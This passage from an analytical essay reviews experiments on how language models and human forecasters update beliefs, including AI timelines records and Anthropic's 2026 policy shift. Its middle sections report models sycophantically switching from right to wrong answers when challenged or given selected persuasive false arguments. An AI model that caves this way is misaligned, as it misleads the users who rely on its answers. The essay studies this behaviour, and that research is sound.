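The real models still overreacted after the correction. Excess movement was positive and the slope was negative in every round and with all three versions of the prompt. Credences moved about three times as much in the first update as in later ones. Some of that is reasonable, because the first results reduce uncertainty the most, but the credences moved more than that reduction could explain. Akke and colleagues think the models abandon most of their background knowledge as soon as they see a few data points. In later rounds, the models also kept choosing recipes close to those already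 listed in the prompt, although 92% of their reasoning passages mentioned exploring.

The correction for excess movement probably removes too much. If a model overreacts to one result and recovers after the next, its consecutive changes will also go in opposite directions, so the method will treat part of its real overreaction as noise.

Exaggerated readings are a bigger worry. The credences the judge extracted were clearly overconfident, and Akke and colleagues can't tell whether the judge or the models caused this. Suppose a model goes from 50% to 60%, stays there for a round and then returns to 50%. If the judge reads the 60% as 80% both times, the measured movement rises from 0.02 to 0.18. The correction doesn't remove any of this excess, because it multiplies consecutive changes and the change between the rise and the fall is zero. Akke and colleagues found the same overreaction when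 they inferred beliefs from the recipes each model chose, so the judge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But choices are an imperfect measure too, since a model may keep testing variants of a good recipe to get a good score, without being sure that they are the best.

### Why one study found entrenchment and the other overreaction

The noise correction doesn't explain the disagreement, because independent errors push slopes down and He and colleagues found positive ones. If their judge's errors were typically 5 points and the credences were as spread out as in the example above, the measured forecasting slope of 0.037 would imply a true slope of about 0.078.

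Akke and colleagues did not reanalyse the earlier data, however, and their correction assumes that the errors in different readings are unrelated, which is doubtful when a judge fills in a whole chain in one reply. An error that stays the same throughout the chain can't make the slope positive, because it only pulls the slope towards zero. But the slope can become positive if the judge knows the ending, or if it increasingly overrates the same side as the text gets longer, and the correction wouldn't remove either problem. The positive slopes should therefore survive the correction if the judge's errors were ordinary noise, but nobody has shown that they were.

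The most obvious difference between the studies is that only the chemistry task gives models new data. In a chain of thought, a model can respond only to its own words, and it tends to build on them. In the chemistry task, it gets a few noisy results and gives them too much weight. Background knowledge seems to matter less, since the models overreacted about as much when the chemistry was disguised. New data remains the leading explanation, but no experiment has isolated its effect, and the studies also used different models, judges and questions.

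Models don't always overreact to new evidence. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models new information that conflicted with what they had concluded so far, in puzzles about general rules and their exceptions. Confirmation bias was significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. By contrast, *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) reports that models given a series of news items changed their forecasts in response to minor fluctuations, while the forecasters they were compared with held steady. Models may resemble the people who overrated weak cards and underrated strong ones. An exception to a rule can be decisive evidence, while a news item or a few noisy measurements usually aren't.

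A single model can also show both faults. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured models' confidence by asking them about a question again with no memory of their first answer, which is impossible with people. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, were biased towards their own earlier choice and reluctant to change it. But they also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed with them, which no Bayesian would do.

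The two results might come from the same fault, measured at different intervals. Akke and colleagues recorded credences once per round, after the model had finished reasoning. Suppose a weak result should move a model from 50% to 60%, and five steps of reasoning with a slope of 0.1 then carry it to 66%. The model is entrenching within the round, but someone who sees only 50% and 66% will conclude that it overreacted to the result. Testing this conjecture would require credences from within each round as well as between rounds.

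### Answering the same question repeatedly

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models without new data or a judge. They had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with their earlier answers in view. Each answer is a single letter, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability the model gave to each option. The model receives no new information except its own answers, so these probabilities should stay the same on average.

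On a commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when Kim and colleagues began the prompt with five answers the model had given independently. They also reduced the drift by training the models to match their own later probabilities.

Part of the early drift may come from how odd the task is. Llama was right on 78% of the commonsense questions when it answered them once, but on only 50% when the researchers took its answer from the repeated responses. With the five independent answers in the prompt, its accuracy returned to 78%. Kim and colleagues also found that less drift did not always mean better calibration.

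### Changing an answer under challenge

Many other experiments record only whether a model changes its answer, which raises the same problem as counting changes of verdict. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a model switches when a suggestion pushes it by at least as much as its current answer leads the suggested one. A model that rarely switches may therefore have started with large leads, regardless of how well it resists suggestion. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 trials with eleven frontier models and found that challenges had several times as much effect when the model was nearly undecided.

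Models also change their answers when nobody gives them a reason. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers on a difficult exam after just reconsidering the questions, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. An experiment on persuasion therefore needs a comparison without the persuasion. Huang and Zhang made this comparison by repeating every trial with the challenge deleted.

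Being challenged can make a model much less accurate. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that, when challenged, two small models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 42% and 43% of trials, but from a wrong answer to the right one in only 12.5% and 14%. At rates of 42% and 12.5%, a model that starts with 60 right answers out of 100 would lose 25 and gain 5, ending with 40. This imbalance may depend on model size. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that in two model families it shrank as models got larger and disappeared in those with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

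Some yielding is rational, because people who object to an answer are often right, and nothing in the model's input shows that the experimenter objects to every answer. *BASIL* (2025) tries to separate reasonable updating from sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, and still finds sycophantic changes in several models.

Models switch answers more often when the arguments are chosen for their persuasiveness. For each question, *Who Flips?* (2026) took the wrong argument that had changed the answers of the most models and gave it to every model. This raised the rate of switching by up to 23.6 percentage points, though for GPT-5.1 it rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. The test is an experimental version of Yudkowsky's clever arguer, except that its arguments were selected by trial and error.

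The order of arguments also affects models' beliefs, although a Bayesian should reach the same credence from the same evidence in any order. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports an experiment that placed the same item at different positions in a list of ten, where the other nine were neutral. In four models, the item moved the stated belief further when it came first. Letting Qwen3 reason before answering reduced this advantage by the equivalent of about a 12% change in the odds. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that reasoning models are generally less sensitive to order than other models. Favouring early evidence is the opposite of base-rate neglect, which gives the latest argument the most weight. But the models in these experiments saw all the evidence at once, whereas a strategist hears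 arguments weeks apart.

The effect of repetition may be more relevant to AI strategy, where many essays make the same point. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), paraphrases of one document were often almost as persuasive to language models as separate documents.

### How far the results apply to people

Language models share some human errors. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) tests Qwen3-32B in a forecasting experiment designed for people. Like people, the model overreacted most when changes in a series were temporary and least when they were lasting. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that a theory of human reasoning predicts a larger share of the logical mistakes in more capable models than in less capable ones.

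These similarities are too limited to justify applying the numbers from one to the other. Models learn from human writing, so they may reproduce human mistakes, but developers then train them to be helpful, which could make them give in to objections more readily than a strategist with a reputation to protect. Models also differ greatly from one another. If one changes 12% of its answers on reflection and another changes 74%, it is unclear which resembles a person.

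Written reasoning may also be a poor record of what changes a model's answer. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* finds that a model's beliefs were much the same before and after a chain of thought, which suggests that the reasoning often justified a conclusion the model had already reached. In the early rounds of the games in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), the beliefs that researchers read from a model's internal state followed Bayes' rule much better than the beliefs it stated.

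The methods carry over to people better than the numerical results do. An investigator with at least three dated credences per person can use the slope correction from Akke and colleagues. However, people remember their last answer and may repeat it to seem consistent, so their reporting errors are less likely to be independent. The investigator should also ask some people to reconsider without giving them a new argument, because a reversal that happens without one is not evidence of how they respond to arguments.

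Neither He and colleagues nor Akke and colleagues gave a model a deliberation ladder, but it would be easy to do. A researcher could present the analyst's four arguments about publishing to a model in all 24 orders, starting fresh each time, and record its credence after every argument. A Bayesian would finish at the same credence each time, so any spread in the final credences beyond measurement noise would be an effect of order. No one can run this experiment on the analyst herself, because after the first run she would already have heard all four arguments.

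## What records of AI forecasts and strategy show, and how to test them

An investigator can't rerun the analyst's reading, but people leave records of what they thought at the time. In AI, some of the most carefully dated records are forecasts of when very capable systems will arrive. Because these forecasts don't evaluate interventions, they can't show whether anyone reverses too often on strategy, but they do show what a record must contain before anyone can apply the test to it.

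### Forecasts of when AI will arrive

The forecasting site Metaculus publishes the median of its users' forecasts. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a fairly low bar for generality, and Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a higher one. Copies of the two questions from different dates give these medians:

| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
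|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| September 2026 | | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* records the February 2026 value, and a later copy on the same site records the March value. A reader quoted the September value in a blog comment.

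Both medians moved later for more than a year and then fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Each series changed direction three times, but two of the first series' turns come from a 13-day shift in the summer of 2025. The count also depends on which days someone happened to save the page.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have left a more informative record, because they give reasons. They work at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. They mainly forecast when TED-AI will arrive, their term for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians they gave up to January 2026, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moves each man's median about a year and a half earlier.

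| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | An argument from benchmarks; the team's first model |
| July 2025 | | 2033 | Corrections to that model; signs that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027*; early results from a new model |
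| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, with personal adjustments |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | AI completing longer tasks sooner than expected |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | slightly sooner | New methods that gave similar answers |

Three months later their forecasts moved again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call this report the biggest single influence on their new forecasts. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's previous median was about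 2030.

Each man has changed direction once since April 2025, moving later through 2025 and sooner in 2026. The project treats a bare year as the middle of that year, so Kokotajlo's movement up to August 2026 was

1.5² + 0.5² + 0.45² + 1.5² + 0.57² ≈ 5.3 squared years

although his median finished less than five months from where it began. The same convention produces part of Lifland's record. His move from "2035" to "January 2035" counts as half a year, and he may hardly have changed his mind.

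Lifland's two large moves in 2025 came mainly from the team correcting its own model and then replacing it. Correcting a model is more like finding an arithmetic mistake than learning a fact about AI.

### Why these series cannot show overreaction

Kokotajlo's 5.3 squared years could be too much or too little movement. For estimates of a quantity, expected movement equals the expected fall in variance, and his list of medians doesn't include the variance. If the standard deviation of his forecast was eight years in April 2025, a fall to 7.7 years by August 2026 would account for all of his movement. If the standard deviation stayed at eight years, all of the movement was excess. As AI Futures Project told a reader, uncertainty should shrink on average, but it can easily grow if AI starts to look further off, because the forecast then spreads over more years.

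The theorem also concerns means, and these are medians. The two can move in opposite directions, and may have done so on Metaculus between July and August 2025. The median date for weakly general AI moved 13 days earlier, while the probability that users gave to dates after 2200 rose from 1.5% to 2.3%. If the extra 0.8 percentage points came from the years around the median, about 173 years before 2200, that shift alone moved the mean at least 0.008 × 173 = 1.4 years later. Movement, measured as squared change, would then have been more than a thousand times larger for the mean than for the median.

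The martingale property does not apply to medians, so a forecaster's median date for an event can drift later while nothing happens, even if she reasons correctly. Suppose she thinks the event is equally likely to happen on any given day, however long she has already waited, and her median is two years away. Each day without the event moves her whole forecast one day later. For her mean, this delay is exactly balanced by the small chance that the event happens today, which would bring the forecast back to the present. But her median is only 0.69 times as far away as her mean, so it would move earlier by less if the event happened. That chance offsets only 0.69 days of each one-day delay, so she should expect her median to move about 0.31 days later per day.

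The Metaculus series looks much like this. The median date for weakly general AI was 720 days away in December 2024 and 759 days away in July 2026. The date had moved 20 months later in 19 months, which is roughly what would happen if users learned only that the system had not arrived yet. By late October it was only 312 days away. The passing of time can't explain that change, or Kokotajlo's changes in 2025, when his median moved almost two and a half years later in nine months.

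A crowd's membership also changes. The harder Metaculus question had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,900 in October 2026, so newcomers could have shifted the median without anyone changing their mind.

The definitions used in forecasts have also shifted. Extending Kokotajlo's series back to 2018 would add about 800 squared years of movement, because his median went from 2070 to 2050 and then to 2030. But the project inferred the first two dates from the probabilities he gave to human-level AI by 2040, and the third was his forecast for a "point of no return", so some of the apparent change must come from the change in question.

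A more recent switch came in August 2026, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) announced that the forecasters' dates would now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters had previously been unclear about this, and some of them had already been making that assumption. Suppose a forecaster gives TED-AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2029 if nobody slows it down, and gives a 25% chance to a slowdown that would prevent it. Her overall credence is 0.75 × 0.6 = 45%. If she switches from reporting the 45% to reporting the 60%, her reported median moves from after 2029 to before it, even though her beliefs haven't changed.

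Readers can also confuse a forecast's median with its most likely year. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained. Several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated the delay. In August 2026 his median moved earlier while his most likely year moved later, from 2027 to 2028, so someone who wanted to report a reversal could have picked either.

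### A forecast that fits the test

A fixed deadline removes most of these problems. In early 2028, people should know whether TED-AI arrived before 2028. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog noted that Kokotajlo's credence in an arrival before 2028 had fallen from 25% to 23% by August 2026. In November, he and his colleagues gave credences between 35% and 65%.

If Kokotajlo is at the top of that range, his movement so far is 0.02² + 0.42² = 0.18, nearly all of it from one step. That is close to 0.1875, the total movement expected of a rational person who starts at 25%. If he is at the bottom, his movement is 0.015. Neither figure is suspicious, since a rational person at 23% can have up to a 35% chance of reaching 65% at some point.

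His own model had given less than a 4% chance to AI accelerating progress as much as METR's report implied, which makes a large jump in his forecast easier to justify. If such a report had a 4% chance of appearing and would raise his forecast from 23% to 65%, his forecast only had to fall to about 21% in the other 96% of cases for the average to stay at 23%. A fall that small would be easy to miss, so a person's forecast can seem steady for months and then jump without breaking the martingale rule.

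In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that some people are going too far too fast in response to this episode. He also thinks many of the updates correct an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. Different people could be making these two mistakes, or one person could have made both by ignoring the earlier signs and then treating the report as conclusive.

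The facts are also disputed. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from their report. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than in benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, some of the November jump will reverse and count as excess movement.

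Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that nearly everybody except the heads of AI companies expected too little. This is consistent with people updating too slowly, though wrong forecasts alone can't confirm it.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Companies also reverse their strategies in public. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic seems to have gone from favouring a slowdown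 to resisting one and back again in under a year.

But the February policy change concerned what Anthropic would do alone while its rivals carried on. Amodei's essay proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to only the first proposal without waiting for others. Someone who believed all year that a lone pause would hand the lead to less careful developers, and that a joint slowdown would make everyone safer, could support both announcements without changing her credences.

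Some facts had changed in between. Anthropic says the share of its AI research led by its model Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Amodei wrote in September that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry. Faster progress gives someone who accepts the same arguments as before a reason to want more time.

The company's incentives differed too. Pausing alone would lose it customers and investment, while a joint slowdown would also hold back its competitors. Competition also makes it less open. Mother Jones reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence withheld from METR's report was proprietary and could have helped competitors. None of this shows that either announcement was insincere, but the company could have published the same words whether it had changed its mind about the risk or had only noticed a commercial advantage.

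A policy is also a commitment that many people negotiate, and a company may drop a promise because it no longer expects to keep it. A belief stream would require asking Amodei in both February and September for his credences that a lone pause would lower catastrophic risk and that a joint slowdown would. Karnofsky's remark that his odds of doing good are barely above even is the right kind of credence, but measuring movement requires at least two readings, and this is only one.

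### Recording credences on strategy

An investigator testing strategic judgments should therefore collect the credences directly. The first difficulty is wording a claim so that its meaning stays fixed. "Publishing capability tests helps" is a different claim each year, because governments and companies change, so a person could move from 60% to 40% on it without revising any earlier belief. A fixed claim could be "If the three largest AI companies publish their full cyberattack test results during 2027, an AI catastrophe before 2050 will be less probable than if they publish none." Participants should also estimate the size of the effect, since a verdict can reverse when only the size has changed.

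Forecasters should answer on dates chosen in advance. The AI Futures Project planned quarterly updates, but other work delayed its summer post, and it rushed out the November one because the subject seemed urgent. This is sensible for a blog, but someone who reports mainly in dramatic weeks will record their most extreme estimates and miss some of the later moves back, which would show overreaction.

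The best reporting interval is a compromise between limiting false movement and detecting crossings. With typical reporting errors of 5 points, monthly reports over two years add about 0.12 of false movement to a stream, while quarterly reports add 0.04. But quarterly reports allow only eight changes, so they can show very few crossings. An investigator can do both by collecting credences every month, counting crossings in all of them and computing movement from every third one.

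To measure the noise, the investigator can ask some questions twice in one sitting, first for the probability that publishing lowers the risk and half an hour later for the probability that it doesn't. The two answers should add up to 100%, and half the average squared discrepancy from that total estimates the error variance. Typical discrepancies of 7 points therefore imply errors of about 5 points. Participants who remember their first answer will appear too consistent, so the investigator will underestimate the noise and subtract too little.

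Careful people make these errors too. In the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one forecaster first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After examining his numbers more closely, he decided he was close to Lifland on both main milestones. He added, "My views aren't that stable on reflection".

Forecasters also need to record their reason for each change when they make it. Lifland moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, and the only reason he now remembers is that he had spent time around people who expected AI sooner. Even a reason recorded at the time can be incomplete. Kokotajlo wrote in February 2025 that an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had convinced him, but probably only because events such as a slowdown in one stage of AI training had already shaped his intuitions. A form could ask participants how far they would have moved on the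 new fact alone, and how far on the argument alone.

Forecasters' reasons can also show learning that isn't visible in their credences. A reader of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* asked the forecasters to publish their disagreements with their past selves, which the reader thought would be more interesting than new dates. The reader had learned several things in 2025, some of which made early AGI (AI with general human-level ability) more likely and others less likely, and their median had moved by perhaps a year.

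The investigator has to fix the crossing thresholds before the first report, and require more crossings when testing more people. With thirty participants, to keep the chance of falsely accusing anyone below 5%, the investigator must require sixteen crossings between 40% and 60% from each person instead of eight, or five between 20% and 80% instead of three. Only a very erratic person would reach sixteen in two years of monthly reports, so the individual test guards against extreme cases, and most of the information will come from pooling the participants' reports.

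### Arguments in different orders

Records like these mix arguments with news, so they can't isolate the effect of argument, but an experiment can. An investigator can randomly divide a large group of people who haven't heard the analyst's four arguments into two halves. One half reads the arguments in the order for, against, for, against, and the other half starts with an argument against. Because everyone has read the same material by the end, the two groups should finish with the same average credence if they respond rationally.

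People who neglect base rates would finish with different credences depending on which argument they read last. In the earlier example with an α of 0.5, those who read an opposing argument last would finish at 33%, and those who read a supporting one last would finish at 67%. If final credences in each group have a standard deviation of 25 points, a test with nine people per group would have about an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Detecting a 10-point difference with the same probability would take about a hundred people per group.

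The arguments need careful editing so that each makes sense alone. On a deliberation ladder, each step often answers the one before it, so a reader who sees the fourth step first may not see its point. Participants should also be told at the start that they will read two arguments on each side, or they may reasonably wonder who chose the first one and why. As in the experiments on language models, a third group should reconsider the question without reading any argument.

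The investigator can test for too little movement with one extra question. Before participants read the next argument, they are asked what they expect their credence to be afterwards, averaged over the ways it might change. Someone who is at 30% and expects an average of 40% can foresee a change in her own view. She may distrust her future judgment, so the investigator should also ask whether she thinks the change would be justified.

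### Partial questions that will resolve

We may never learn whether the claim about publishing is true, but we can check predictions that follow from several of the arguments about it. If publishing informs governments, some regulator should cite the published results, and if it intensifies a race, rivals should shorten their own testing after a publication. AI Futures Project already does something similar by grading the predictions in *AI 2027*, and estimated in August 2026 that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

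Participants should say in advance how each answer would change their view. Suppose the analyst is at 50% on publishing and gives a 1 in 3 chance that at least two governments will cite the results in new rules by the end of 2027. She says she would go to 60% if they do and 45% if they don't, which is consistent because 1/3 × 60 + 2/3 × 45 = 50. If two governments cite the results and she moves to 80% instead of 60%, the investigator can ask what else she learned. If she stays at 50%, either she has ignored the result or some other news has offset it.

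This comparison can detect errors made when the forecast is near 50%, which the excess movement test misses. But it uses the analyst's own plan as the standard. If she gave government citations too much weight in the plan, she could follow it exactly and still overreact to them.

### Sample size and shared news

By Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb, the pooled test needs starting uncertainties that add up to at least 3. This takes at least 12 questions that start at 50%, all of which must be settled. If two years of evidence lower the average uncertainty of an open question only from 0.25 to 0.20, each question contributes 0.05, and the test needs 60 of them. Questions that resolve soon therefore contribute much more to the test than open ones.

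Twelve is also far too few to detect a modest bias, which even a hundred streams can easily miss.

Asking more people about the same intervention is a poor way to reach a hundred, because people who follow AI read the same news. Mother Jones describes METR's report as the most influential new evidence behind the alarm of November 2026, and Lifland and colleagues all changed their beliefs in the same direction after it. If the report proves misleading, many people will change back together, and an investigator who treats their reversals as independent will count one misleading report as dozens of cases of overreaction.

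A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If the excess movements of n people have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, thirty strategists are worth about two, and no number of them could be worth more than two. With a correlation of 0.1, thirty are worth about eight.

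Asking more questions helps only if different news affects the answers. A report that AI is accelerating could change someone's views on pausing development, restricting chip exports and publishing test results at once. The investigator should include interventions whose merits depend on things other than the pace of AI progress, spread the questions over several years, and treat everyone's response to one major report as close to a single observation. The experiment with different orders largely avoids this problem, because news during the experiment reaches both groups and its effects cancel out when the groups are compared.
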